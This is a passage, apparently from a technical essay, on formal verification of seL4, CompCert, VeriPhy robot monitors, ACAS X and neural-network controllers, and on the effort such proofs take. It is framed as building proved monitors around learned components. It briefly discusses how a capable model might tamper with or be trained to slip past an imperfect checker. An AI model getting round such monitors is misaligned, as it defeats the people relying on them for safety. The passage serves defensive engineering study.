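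The three studies found that code size grows with specification size, proof size with the square of specification size, and labour with proof size. Klein and colleagues suggest that labour should therefore grow with the square of specification size, but point out that two of the studies measured specification size differently. The 2013 study counted lines of specification for each kernel operation, while the 2015 study counted definitions for each lemma, and nobody had yet shown that one measure tracks the other.

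No formula of this kind can work for every program, either. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and the Lean proof mentioned earlier is 13 million lines long. Matichuk also describes the opposite case, a program with 100,000 lines of confusing code whose main function returns immediately without running any of it. He claims only that most real software is not like this, because people have to understand it well enough to believe it works.

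### A test on six systems

Heiser's 2025 post on Microkerneldude criticizes a table in a peer-reviewed paper that he does not name. The table lists proof-to-code ratios for six systems, from 20 for seL4 down to 5 for Ironclad, and seems to show that proving software has become several times more efficient. Besides the problem with sorting functions described earlier, Heiser objects that a ratio is informative only if the two quantities grow in proportion. If proof size grows with the square of specification size, a system with twice the specification has twice the proof-to-specification ratio, even if the teams that proved the two systems are equally good.

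He asked for the line counts behind the ratios and published them. One ratio, for the system he calls YYY, fell from 7.5 in the paper to about 2.3 with the new counts.

As a rough test using these counts, suppose seL4 were the only finished project and someone used it to forecast the proof lengths of the other five from the lengths of their specifications. seL4 has 165,000 lines of proof for 4,900 lines of specification. If proof length grows in proportion to specification length, each line of specification needs 33.7 lines of proof. If it grows with the square of specification length, a specification of *S* lines needs 0.00687*S*² lines of proof. All figures in the table are in thousands of lines.

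| System | Proved with | Code | Specification | Proof | Forecast in proportion | Forecast by the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Proof assistant | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | – | – |
| CertiKOS | Proof assistant | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 47 | 13 |
| SeKVM | Proof assistant | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 57 | 20 |
| Ironclad | Solver | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 118 | 84 |
| XXX (unnamed) | Solver | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 20 | 2.5 |
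| YYY (unnamed) | Solver | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 77 | 36 |

CertiKOS is a kernel, and SeKVM is a hypervisor, like Microsoft's Hyper-V. Ironclad is a set of secure applications and the software they run on.

The proportional forecast for YYY is seven times too high, and the square forecast for CertiKOS is seven times too low. The square rule comes closer on four of the five systems, but I would not treat this as strong support for Heiser, because six systems of such different kinds cannot settle much. One reasonable adjustment, drawn from the same data, reverses the ranking. Heiser cautiously suggests that solvers may cut the amount of proof about fivefold. If we divide the three solver forecasts by five, the proportional rule comes within a factor of 2.4 on every system, while the square rule now misses XXX by a factor of ten.

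Heiser explains XXX by saying that effort grows with the square of size only in large systems. In a small system, the effort that is fixed or grows in proportion to size can outweigh the squared part.

Code size also predicts proof size fairly well. The square of code size, calibrated on seL4, gives a forecast of 96,000 lines of proof for CertiKOS, which is almost exactly right and far closer than either forecast from specification size. For SeKVM it gives 33,000, which is better than the forecast proportional to specification size but a little worse than the one based on its square. Microkerneldude acknowledges the good fit but calls the comparison meaningless, because code size doesn't measure how much was proved about the code. He is right in principle, and with only two systems, the fit could be luck.

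The two rules disagree more as the specification shrinks, so for wrappers their disagreement matters more than either rule's average error. For a monitor with a 500-line specification, the proportional rule predicts about 17,000 lines of proof and the square rule about 1,700. At the seL4 group's usual pace, one person would need a little over a year to write the larger proof and about six weeks to write the smaller one.

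### Dividing a system into modules

If cost does grow with the square, there is an obvious way to reduce it. Let *V* be the cost of proving a system whose specification has size *S*, so that *V* = *cS*² for some constant *c*. Now split the system into *k* independent modules, each with a specification of size *S*/*k*. One module costs

*c*(*S*/*k*)² = *V*/*k*²

and all *k* of them together cost

*k* × *V*/*k*² = *V*/*k*

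Five modules would therefore cost a fifth as much as the undivided system. Microkerneldude presents this derivation and immediately calls it vastly over-simplified.

It assumes, among other things, that the modules are the same size. If one module keeps 80 percent of the specification, proving that module alone costs 64 percent (0.8²) of the original total, however finely the team divides the rest.

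It also assumes that dividing a system adds nothing to the specification. In practice each module needs a description of what the others may rely on. If this adds *i* lines to every module, the total becomes

*k* × *c*(*S*/*k* + *i*)² = *c*(*S*²/*k* + 2*Si* + *ki*²)

The last term grows with *k*, so splitting the system into more than *S*/*i* modules increases the proof effort. With seL4's 4,900 lines and 500 extra lines per module, five modules would take nearly half the original effort instead of a fifth, and the largest possible saving would be around 60 percent, at about ten modules. The formula leaves out the work of proving that the modules together do what the whole system should.

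The most important assumption is that the modules are independent. If an invariant refers to data that every module can change, the team has to check it against every module, so splitting saves no effort. Many of seL4's invariants are of this kind. Splitting also saves no effort if proof effort grows only in proportion to the specification's size, even when the modules are perfectly independent.

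A wrapper may be easier than a kernel to divide into independent parts. Klein expects programs that run above a kernel to be easier to prove because, as Heiser explained in his 2009 message, the proved kernel already controls what they can do. A monitor in its own protected memory is independent in the sense that no other program can change its data without permission, though the parts of its own code could still depend heavily on one another.

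### Invariants, false lemmas and rework

Much of the uncertainty comes from work that no one can list at the start, such as finding the right invariants. For the car approaching a wall, "no collision yet" was too weak, and somebody had to think of the condition on stopping distance instead. That is easy for one car on a straight road, but in a kernel, an engineer may discover that an invariant is too weak only when the proof for an operation elsewhere in the kernel cannot be completed.

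Strengthening the invariant then creates work elsewhere, because every operation has to preserve the new version, including operations whose proofs were already finished. An invariant found late therefore takes more work than one found early, and a list of the final invariants does not show the order in which people found them.

A stuck proof may also mean that the lemma is false. An engineer can spend days on a false lemma before finding a counterexample, and must then work out whether to change the lemma, the program or the specification. Slides from NICTA (2010), the Australian research institute where the team worked, list about 460 bugs found during the seL4 project: 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. Roughly two thirds of the bugs were therefore in the design and specification, which a forecast would have used as its starting point.

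Zhang, Klein and colleagues, in *Simulation Modeling of a Large-Scale Formal Verification Process*, describe how such discoveries forced the team to redo earlier work. A defect found while linking the two specifications could require changes to the Haskell prototype, then to the executable specification, and then to the proof. The team delayed most of the work on the C code until these changes had tapered off, because the proof about the code would reuse the invariants. Starting sooner might have shortened the project, but it risked relying on invariants that would soon change.

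Zhang and the others turned this account into a computer simulation with more than 180 parameters, which they hoped would help plan later projects. They calibrated parts of it from project records and parts from the team leaders' memories. A model with that many parameters, fitted to one project, is better suited to exploring how that project might have gone differently than to forecasting another.

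*Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) proposes breaking a proof into planned steps and basing estimates on those steps rather than on past projects. It reports a trial on a small kernel whose verification was still under way, where a project manager who was new to proofs found the detailed plan useful. This is some evidence that planning helps people keep track of a proof, but one unfinished kernel is not enough to judge how accurate the estimates are.

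In 2015, Jeffery, Staples and colleagues listed more than thirty questions about productivity in *An empirical research agenda for understanding formal methods productivity* and found little evidence on any of them. Their group, Trustworthy Systems, lists open problems in *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, including how much rework new invariants cause and how much longer a project already under way will take.

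## CompCert: a proved compiler that checks the output of unproved parts

The first seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. CompCert compiles most of the C language and has a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. Xavier Leroy led the project in France, and it was intended for critical software such as avionics. Some of CompCert's steps rely on unproved code, so a small proved program checks each result before the compiler uses it, much as a monitor checks the output of a learned component.

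### What the proof establishes

CompCert's specification is semantic preservation, meaning that the compiled program must behave as the source program prescribes. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on the proof, said in an interview with ETAPS that a first challenge was to give a realistic mathematical definition of what C programs mean.

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, counts three things as behaviour: whether a program stops, whether it "goes wrong" by doing something undefined such as reading past the end of an array, and what inputs and outputs it exchanges with the outside world. The theorem does not require the two programs to have identical behaviours. C lets the compiler choose the order in which it evaluates parts of an expression, so the compiled program may have fewer possible behaviours than the source. A compiler may also delete a division by zero if the program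 never uses the result, and then the compiled program no longer crashes. For a source program *S* and a compiled program *C*, the theorem is therefore:

If *S* cannot go wrong, every behaviour of *C* is also a behaviour of *S*.

This is refinement, as in the seL4 proof. If someone proves that a monitor's C code never goes wrong and never approves a forbidden action, the compiled monitor never approves one either. But the theorem does not limit running time or memory. A program that should fit in its allotted stack memory, judging by its source code, can run out after compilation, so a monitor's developers would have to check stack use separately.

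The theorem applies only when CompCert produces a program. As Leroy points out, a compiler that always returned an error message would also satisfy it. He leaves it to ordinary testing to check whether CompCert succeeds on useful programs.

### Size and labour

In 2009 CompCert had 42,000 lines of Rocq and had taken about 3 person-years. According to Leroy, 14 percent of the lines (about 5,900) were the compiler itself, 10 percent (about 4,200) defined the languages involved, and 76 percent (about 32,000) were proof. That is between five and six lines of proof per line of code, about a quarter of seL4's ratio.

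Later figures come from Leroy's slides *Verifying a compiler* (2011) and, for 2018, from the Hasp Project's university lecture *Formal Verification of Compilers*. The back end in the first row turns a simplified C-like language into processor instructions.

| Version | Lines of Rocq | Person-years | Lines per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back end only, 2009 | 37,000 | 2 | 18,500 |
| Whole compiler, 2009 | 42,000 | 3 | 14,000 |
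| Whole compiler, 2011 | 50,000 | 4 | 12,500 |
| Whole compiler, 2018 | 100,000 | 6 | 17,000 |

CompCert's pace was close to the seL4 group's 14,000 to 18,000 lines of proof per person-year, although the two groups used different proof assistants. The comparison is rough because the CompCert lines include code and specifications, and the person-years are round numbers. CompCert took less effort than seL4 mainly because it needed far less proof.

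One reason is that a compiler is easy to divide into parts. CompCert works in 14 passes, with eight intermediate languages between C and the processor's instructions. Each pass has its own proof of semantic preservation, and these proofs combine into one for the whole sequence, because two translations that each preserve behaviour also preserve it when run one after the other. A pass takes 1,500 to 3,000 lines, including its proof, and most of the languages take 300 to 600 lines to define. Those definitions are extra work created by splitting the system, but the split seems to have been worthwhile. An early version handled register allocation and several related steps in one pass, and the proof became simpler overall when Leroy split that pass in two.

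Writing the compiler in Rocq's own language also helped. Programs in that language never change data in place, so the developers had no invariants to prove about stray writes through pointers. A tool then translates the compiler into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, but this adds the tool and the OCaml compiler to the trusted base. A monitor could use the same method if it can tolerate some loss of speed.

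Porting the back end to a second processor family, ARM, took about three weeks, plus three more to separate the processor-dependent parts from the rest. The seL4 ports described earlier took much longer, though they also covered security properties and privileged hardware.

### Finding a colouring and checking one

A program may use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage cells on which it does arithmetic. Register allocation assigns variables to registers. Two variables conflict, and cannot share a register, if the program needs both values at the same time.

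Compilers often treat this as a graph-colouring problem. Each variable is a point, a line joins each pair of variables that conflict, and each register is a colour. The compiler must give joined points different colours.

Suppose there are four variables and two registers, and that *a* conflicts with *b*, *b* with *c*, and *c* with *d*. A simple search might notice that *a* and *d* do not conflict and put both in register 1. Then *b* has to go in register 2, and there is no register left for *c*, which conflicts with *b* and *d*. The search must go back and move *d*. One answer that works is:

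*a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = 1, *d* = 2

Checking this answer means comparing the two ends of each of the three lines once: 1 and 2, 2 and 1, 1 and 2. They all differ, so the colouring is valid, no matter how many mistakes the search made before finding it. If *a* also conflicted with *c*, then *a*, *b* and *c* would form a triangle, and two registers would not be enough. The compiler would have to "spill" a variable, or keep it in slower memory.

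Searching for a register assignment quickly becomes much more work than checking one as the number of variables grows. *Formal Verification of Coalescing Graph-Coloring Register Allocation* (Blazy, Robillard and Appel, 2010) reports that the graphs CompCert builds for an encryption program averaged 113 variables and 586 conflicts. With 32 registers, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to assign 113 variables, but checking one of them takes 586 comparisons and a little work for each variable. No known method finds the best assignment quickly for every graph, so compilers use complicated rules of thumb that usually do well.

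CompCert leaves the search to an unproved OCaml program. The proved checker then tests three conditions:

1. Variables that conflict with each other are in different places.
2. No variable is in a register that it conflicts with, such as one that a function call may overwrite.
3. Whole numbers are in places meant for whole numbers, and fractional numbers in places meant for those.

If any condition fails, the compiler stops with an error. The developers also proved that the code that lists the conflicts is correct, since a check against an incomplete list could miss a conflict.

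Leroy proves that this arrangement is as trustworthy as a fully proved compiler. Let Validate(*S*, *C*) be a checker that returns true or false. The developers need to prove only one fact about it:

If Validate(*S*, *C*) = true, then *C* preserves the behaviour of *S*.

A compiler can run the unproved search, pass on the result if Validate returns true, and otherwise report an error. Everything this compiler produces is correct because it has passed the check. As with the car's monitor, the argument doesn't depend on where the proposals come from, so a neural network could propose the colourings. But it assumes that the search can only propose an answer and cannot tamper with the checker. CompCert links the search and the checker into one program, which is reasonable when the same developers write both. A learned component that can run its own code would need the kind of isolation that seL4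 provides.

### A larger checker, and the price of proving the search

*Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) extended the idea from the colouring to the whole job of allocating registers and moving values to and from memory. Its checker compares the program before and after allocation, working backwards from the end and tracking which variable must equal which register for the two versions to agree.

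For example, suppose a function receives *x* in register R1 and *y* in R2, computes *t* = *x* + *y*, and returns *t* × *y*. A correct allocation stores the sum in R1 and then multiplies R1 by R2. For the original and allocated multiplications to agree, R1 must hold *t* and R2 must hold *y*. The addition puts *t* in R1 if R1 and R2 held *x* and *y* beforehand. They do when the function starts, so the checker accepts the allocation.

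Now suppose a faulty allocator stores the sum in R2 and multiplies R2 by itself. The multiplications agree only if *t* and *y* both equal R2. But the addition has overwritten R2 with the sum, while *y* has not changed, so nothing guarantees that *y* equals R2. The checker rejects the result.

This checker has 350 lines of code and needed 900 lines of proof. Rideau and Leroy compare that with the two alternatives:

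| How CompCert can handle register allocation and spilling | Lines of proof |
|---|---|
| Unproved code, with one proved checker for the whole job | 900 |
| Proved code, with a proved checker for the colouring only | 4,300 |
| Proved code throughout, including the colouring search | more than 10,000 |

They describe this as a tenfold reduction in proof effort. The reduction is about fivefold compared with the original CompCert, which already used a checker for the colouring. They do not report the labour separately, but at CompCert's average pace in 2009, 1,250 lines of code and proof would take one person about a month.

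Blazy and colleagues' search has 600 lines of code and 4,800 lines of proof. Only 650 of the proof lines show that the resulting colouring is valid, and 300 show that the search always finishes. Another 3,300 concern the lists in which the search records which variables to try next. These lists save time, but each step has to keep them accurate, so they need invariants, just as seL4's bookkeeping did. A checker takes little effort to prove correct, largely because it has no such bookkeeping.

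Proving the search has the advantage that the compiler can never fail at that step, whereas a checker may reject a correct result. Rideau and Leroy saw no false alarms on CompCert's test programs, and the checker caught several mistakes in their own new spilling code. But it would need an extension to accept some legitimate optimisations, such as recomputing a constant instead of storing it.

A checker also makes it easy to replace the search. An intern at Gallium, a French research group working on CompCert, tried a completely different allocation method, based on integer linear programming, and reused Rideau and Leroy's checker. The new search needed no proof, although compiling the benchmarks took about five minutes instead of two seconds and the compiled programs were not consistently faster. The intern had to update the checker because CompCert's intermediate languages had changed since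 2010. For a wrapper, this suggests that retraining the learned component needs no new proof, but changing what its outputs mean could take a good deal of work.

The approach also works beyond register allocation. Tristan and Leroy's *Formal Verification of Translation Validators* proves two more checkers correct, both for optimisations that reorder instructions so that the processor wastes less time.

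### Random tests of the compiler

In 2009, CompCert's trusted base also included the parser that reads the C text, the assembler and linker that produce the final file, and Rocq itself. Leroy considers the mathematical definitions of C and of the processor's instructions perhaps the most delicate part of this base.

Random testing can expose mistakes of this kind. The tool Csmith generates random C programs, which testers compile with several compilers. If the compiled versions of a program print different results, at least one compiler has made an error. Fasse's master's thesis (2021) reports that such testing found dozens of errors in the widely used C compilers GCC and Clang, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. The later paper *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* cites these 2011 results as evidence that CompCert lacks the bugs usually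 found in the middle stages of compilers, where most optimisation happens.

CompCert optimises less than GCC or Clang, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Even so, an ordinary compiler would be unlikely to do this well. Fasse also mentions an earlier study of thirteen production-quality compilers, all of which mistranslated "volatile", a keyword that C programs often need to communicate correctly with hardware.

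### When checking is cheap

Leroy recommends a proved checker when it is smaller and simpler than the code it checks. This approach works for register allocation because the specification is exact, the checker can judge each answer on its own, and a rejection does little harm. These conditions may not hold for the outputs of a learned component.

A compiler is easy to specify exactly because the source program determines what the compiled program must do. Some learned components are also easy to specify exactly. If an AI model rewrites a program to make it faster, a checker can compare the new version with the old one, and if a model writes a proof in Lean, Lean can check it. For a model that drives a car, "no collisions" is exact only relative to a world model. For a model that gives medical advice, nobody knows how to write down in full what counts as good advice. Developers could still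 prove that the advice follows a partial rule, such as a maximum dose for each drug, but advice that follows the rule could still be terrible.

CompCert's checker can also check each answer on its own. It has both versions of a function and needs no measurements or memory of earlier answers. The monitor for the car approaching a wall is nearly as simple, because its inequality reduces the whole situation to two numbers, but it has to measure them. An AI agent working on a computer is harder to monitor. Reading a confidential file may be harmless, and so may sending an email, but sending an email after reading the file could leak its contents. The monitor would have to record what the agent has read, and the proof of the monitor would need invariants about that record.

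When CompCert rejects a colouring, the programmer gets an error message and can try again with different settings, and the faulty program never runs. Refusing an AI agent's request to delete a file is usually just as harmless, although refusing one step of a half-finished bank transfer may not be. A moving vehicle needs a proved fallback for when a command is refused. CompCert has no such fallback, so the effort of proving CompCert doesn't include that work.

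If rejection is harmless, the component can also keep trying until an output passes. This is safe when the specification is exact, since any colouring that passes is valid, even after a million attempts. But if the specification has a gap, each attempt is another chance for a bad output to pass, and training the model to get past the checker would make that more likely. CompCert's colouring search was never optimised to get past its checker, so its good record is weak evidence about how well an imperfect specification would work against a capable model.

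## Proved safety monitors for aircraft and a ground robot

A monitor for a moving machine, unlike CompCert's checker, needs a fallback that can take over within a fraction of a second, so its developers have to prove facts about motion as well as code.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", an article about the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's department, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

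Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove a slow sorting program correct but not a fast one. They run the fast program in its own virtual machine and let it access the list only through a small proved program, which can reorder the numbers but cannot change, add or delete any. The output therefore contains exactly the original numbers, and the system only has to check their order, which takes one pass. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. Sha remarks that the result would be correct even if a person took the place of the fast program.

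A steering command is harder to judge than a sorted list, because often nobody can say which command is correct. Sha's solution accepts any command after which the simple controller could still recover. His example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

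According to Sha, developers of such a system must prove that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it then works correctly. A kernel such as seL4 helps with the first two proofs, but the third depends on how the machine moves.

### The distance a monitor must test

The monitor described earlier compared an approaching car's distance *d* from a wall with its stopping distance. A real monitor runs only at intervals, and the car keeps moving in between. Let *T* be the longest time between two checks, *v* the speed, *b* the rate at which full braking reduces the speed, and *A* the largest acceleration that the untrusted controller can request.

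Suppose the controller requests an acceleration *a*, somewhere between −*b* and *A*. Before the next check the car travels *vT* + *aT*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *aT*. Full braking from that speed takes another (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b*. The monitor must therefore test whether

*d* ≥ *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b*

This is the simplest case of a condition that Bohrer, Tan and colleagues proved for vehicles that also follow curves, in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019). The table applies this case to a car travelling at 10 metres per second, with *T* = 0.5 seconds, *b* = 5 metres per second squared and *A* = 2 metres per second squared.

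| Requested acceleration | Metres before the next check | Speed at the next check | Metres to stop from there | Metres needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the most allowed) | 5.25 | 11 | 12.1 | 17.35 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| −5 (full braking) | 4.375 | 7.5 | 5.625 | 10 |

At 16 metres from the wall, the monitor would let the car hold its speed but would reject full acceleration and brake instead.

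As before, the invariant is that the car can still stop in time, which is now *d* ≥ *v*²/2*b*. If a request passes the test, the distance left at the next check is at least the stopping distance from the new speed, so the invariant still holds. It also holds throughout the interval, because the spare distance, *d* − *v*²/2*b*, never grows while the car moves forward and brakes no harder than *b*. If the spare distance is not negative at the end, it was not negative earlier. The fallback, full braking, needs exactly *v*²/2*b* metres (10 in this example), so it is available whenever the invariant holds.

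The one-line formula guarantees safety only if the values of *T* and *b* are right. If the monitor can run only once a second, the car needs 25.4 metres instead of 17.35 before it can safely accelerate at full power. It also needs about 25.4 metres if the road is wet and *b* is really 3. On that wet road, a car that accelerated fully when it was 17.35 metres from the wall, because its monitor assumed *b* = 5, would hit the wall at about 7 metres per second.

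### VeriPhy: from a motion model to machine code

KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for programs that control moving things. The user writes the motion as differential equations and the controller as a set of permitted choices, so one proof covers every controller that chooses only from that set.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a chain of tools that leads from such a model to a running monitor. Their main example is a robot that drives towards an obstacle and can change its speed at once, up to a maximum *V*. At top speed the robot covers a distance of *TV* between checks. The model therefore permits any speed up to *V* if *d* ≥ *TV*, and otherwise only a stop. The chain has four steps:

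1. A person proves in KeYmaera X that the model never hits the obstacle. For a model this simple, the proof is usually automatic once the person has supplied the invariants.
2. ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, derives a formula for the monitor and proves that the model permits every decision that satisfies it. For a proposed speed *s*, the heart of the formula is: (*d* ≥ *TV* and 0 ≤ *s* ≤ *V*) or *s* = 0.
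3. The formula refers to exact real numbers, which a processor cannot store. *VeriPhy* therefore represents each number by a lower and an upper limit, both 32-bit integers. A comparison can now come out as true, false or unknown, and the monitor brakes unless the answer is true.
4. CakeML, a compiler with a machine-checked proof like CompCert's, translates the monitor into machine code.

The third step is needed because, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains, rounding can make a mathematically correct ModelPlex formula give wrong results if a programmer copies it directly into code.

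The resulting theorem guarantees that the machine code keeps the robot from hitting the obstacle, whatever the untrusted controller commands, provided that the sensors are accurate and the robot moves as the model describes. A second monitor checks part of the assumption about movement while the robot runs, by testing whether each new distance reading is consistent with the robot's speed and the time since the last check. If a reading is inconsistent, the monitor raises an alarm and the robot can brake, but the proof no longer applies, so braking is not guaranteed to prevent a collision.

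Most of the proof effort appears to have gone into the tools. Bohrer and colleagues added about 7,000 lines of Isabelle proof to an existing 15,000 so that KeYmaera X's proofs could be rechecked independently. Another 150 or so lines specify how the monitor communicates with sensors, motors and the untrusted controller. All of this is reusable, and the same tools produced monitors for a train and for a vehicle that accelerates gradually. The robot's safety proof takes 6.5 seconds to recheck. The paper does not report person-years, so we cannot compare the labour with seL4's.

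The trusted base includes the cores of two proof assistants, about 12,000 lines in all, and an arithmetic solver. The proof also assumes that the untrusted controller cannot write to the monitor's memory. seL4's integrity proof covers this kind of isolation, but *VeriPhy* does not connect its proof to seL4's.

### A small robot and a simulated car

Bohrer and colleagues tried the monitor on a cheap commercial robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. Each round of sensing and control took up to 220 milliseconds, so *TV* was 5.5 centimetres. They started the robot 75 centimetres from an obstacle and gave it a deliberately faulty controller that made it speed up as it got close. The monitor took over when the robot was about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. A correct controller never triggered the fallback. The paper plots individual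 runs but doesn't report how often the monitor intervened overall.

The 2019 study does give rates, for a simulated car that follows a planned path of lines and curves. Its monitor checks that the car stays within a metre of the path and can meet each speed limit in time. The table shows results for a slower and a faster version of a standard steering program, and for amateur human drivers.

| Track | Driver | Average speed (m/s) | Controller broke the monitor's rules | Motion did not fit the model |
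|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | Slower program | 6.3 | 0.1% | 8% |
| Medium turns | Faster program | 12.6 | 0.2% | 14% |
| Medium turns | Human | 9.9 | 1.1% | 41% |
| Tight turns | Slower program | 4.0 | 1.0% | 4% |
| Tight turns | Faster program | 4.7 | 4.7% | 11% |
| Tight turns | Human | 9.7 | 3.6% | 21% |
| Wide, fast curves | Slower program | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide, fast curves | Faster program | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
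| Wide, fast curves | Human | 28.9 | 0.3% | 48% |

The monitor seldom had to overrule the steering programs. The car far more often moved in ways the model did not predict, because the simulator's physics is more complex than the model's lines and arcs. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. That is true of these programs on the two slower tracks, but on the fast track the guarantees applied only a third of the time. The car never broke the safety rules even there, which is evidence from testing rather than proof, but suggests that the margins were generous.

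Proving this model safe took 279 user interactions with KeYmaera X, which filled in almost 54,000 smaller steps automatically. Proving that the car can always reach its goal took 589. This second property matters because a monitor that never let the car move would also be safe. The counts leave out the time people spent thinking between interactions, and choosing invariants was the part that needed human insight. Still, a few hundred interactions is very little compared with seL4's 165,000 hand-written lines. The proof treats the braking rate, the time between checks and the permitted deviation as symbols, so a similar vehicle with different values needs no new proof.

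### Safe regions for aircraft

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners. If another aircraft comes too close, the system gives the pilot an instruction such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

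ACAS X chooses its advice from an enormous table of scores. A computer produced the table by optimisation, penalising each near collision heavily and each interruption of the pilot lightly. The table therefore raises much the same problem as a learned component, since nobody wrote its rules or can work them out by reading it. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) estimates that verifying the table directly would mean considering at least half a trillion cases.

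In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) first worked out, without using the table, where the other aircraft could be for a given instruction to be safe. For example, if the instruction is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, they assume that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g* (the acceleration of gravity) or more until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then keeps climbing at least that fast. The lowest path that fits this description is a curve followed by a straight line, and the real aircraft will be on or above it. An imaginary disc, 500 feet in radius and extending 100 feet up and down, moves along this lowest path. If the other aircraft always stays below the disc or to one side of it, no near collision can happen. The positions from which this is true make up the safe region.

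The researchers wrote this condition in two ways. The first requires the other aircraft to be outside the danger zone at every future moment. The second eliminates time and gives the borders of the region as explicit inequalities, which a computer can check quickly. Using KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, they proved that the first version prevents near collisions and that the second is equivalent to it. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports that they had started by proving safety from the inequalities, which was much harder. The choice between two definitions of "in order" for a sorted list also changed how hard the proof was, on a smaller scale. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) later used this pair of aircraft formulas to demonstrate a general method for carrying a safety proof over when someone rewrites part of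 a model.

A program then checked whether the table's advice at each of its 648.6 billion grid points lay within the safe region. It recorded a counterexample only if the advice failed and some other instruction would have passed. With a three-second delay before the pilot reacts, it found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 percent of the points. The other 97.7 percent include unsafe points where no instruction would have passed.

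One counterexample can be checked by hand. Two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they meet in about 22 seconds. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 50 feet per second, while ours is climbing at 50. If neither pilot does anything, ours climbs about 1,100 feet and the other descends as far, so they pass with roughly 1,000 feet to spare. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If our pilot obeys at once, our aircraft levels off within about six seconds, after gaining about 155 feet, which puts it on a collision course. When the two meet about 16 seconds later, the other has descended to about 90 feet above our starting height, and they pass within 70 feet of each other vertically. The main cause was a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, which the ACAS X developers began improving.

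Many of the roughly 15 billion counterexamples were less alarming because the first condition requires each instruction to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice later. In the 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues proved a more permissive condition, under which an instruction is acceptable if a later one can still prevent the near collision. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react. The comparisons took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

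Jeannin and colleagues used the proved condition to test the table before flight, and also discussed with the developers how to build it into ACAS X. One option was to check each instruction in flight and replace any that failed, which would make the condition a monitor. Testing the table alone is weaker than a proof about the whole system because it covers only the grid points. In flight, the system blends the scores of neighbouring points, and a blend can recommend an instruction that none of those points recommends.

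### Proving the neural network itself

Researchers trained small neural networks to replace the bulky table in ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver that could prove properties of those networks, each of which had 300 neurons. One such property was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching within a certain range of distances. Reluplex was an early demonstration that it's possible to prove properties of a trained network, but such a proof relates one set of inputs to one output. It doesn't establish where the aircraft will be after following the network's advice for a minute.

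Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, supply the missing part with a proved motion model. They take the formula that ModelPlex would normally turn into a monitor and use it as a specification for the network:

For every state in which the invariant holds, the network's output satisfies the monitor's formula.

If a solver proves this, the network can never output anything the monitor would reject. The safety proof for the motion model then applies directly to the network, for unlimited time, without the monitor running.

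The tested networks give vertical advice like that of ACAS X, and each has six layers of 45 neurons, or 270 in total. A separate network handles each possible previous instruction. The analysis covered eight of these networks in encounters where the other aircraft flies level. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and each proof took about 20 minutes on a laptop processor. The other six failed, and the solver took between three and a half and five and a half hours per network to list every region of failure. One network had between 5,000 and 50,000 such regions. In one case, the network changed a previous instruction to climb into a rapid descent, and a near collision followed six seconds later. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, even the two networks that had passed had counterexamples.

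The six failures may be less serious than they look, because Teuber and colleagues used the stricter of Jeannin's conditions, and later advice might still rescue the aircraft in some of the regions. Another of their examples shows why testing alone is a poor substitute for proof. They trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind, and it performed very well on average, but the solver showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its range, where only unlikely gusts would cause trouble.

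The main obstacle is network size, because in the worst case the time their method needs doubles with every added neuron. In 2024 they described their 270 neurons as the frontier for proving properties over a network's whole range of inputs, and cited other recent work that had reached 100. Some solvers could handle networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but only to show that small changes to a particular input do not alter the output, which covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The research has since moved on to driving, in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025). Solvers have probably improved since then, but a large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody has a formula that defines which of its outputs are safe.

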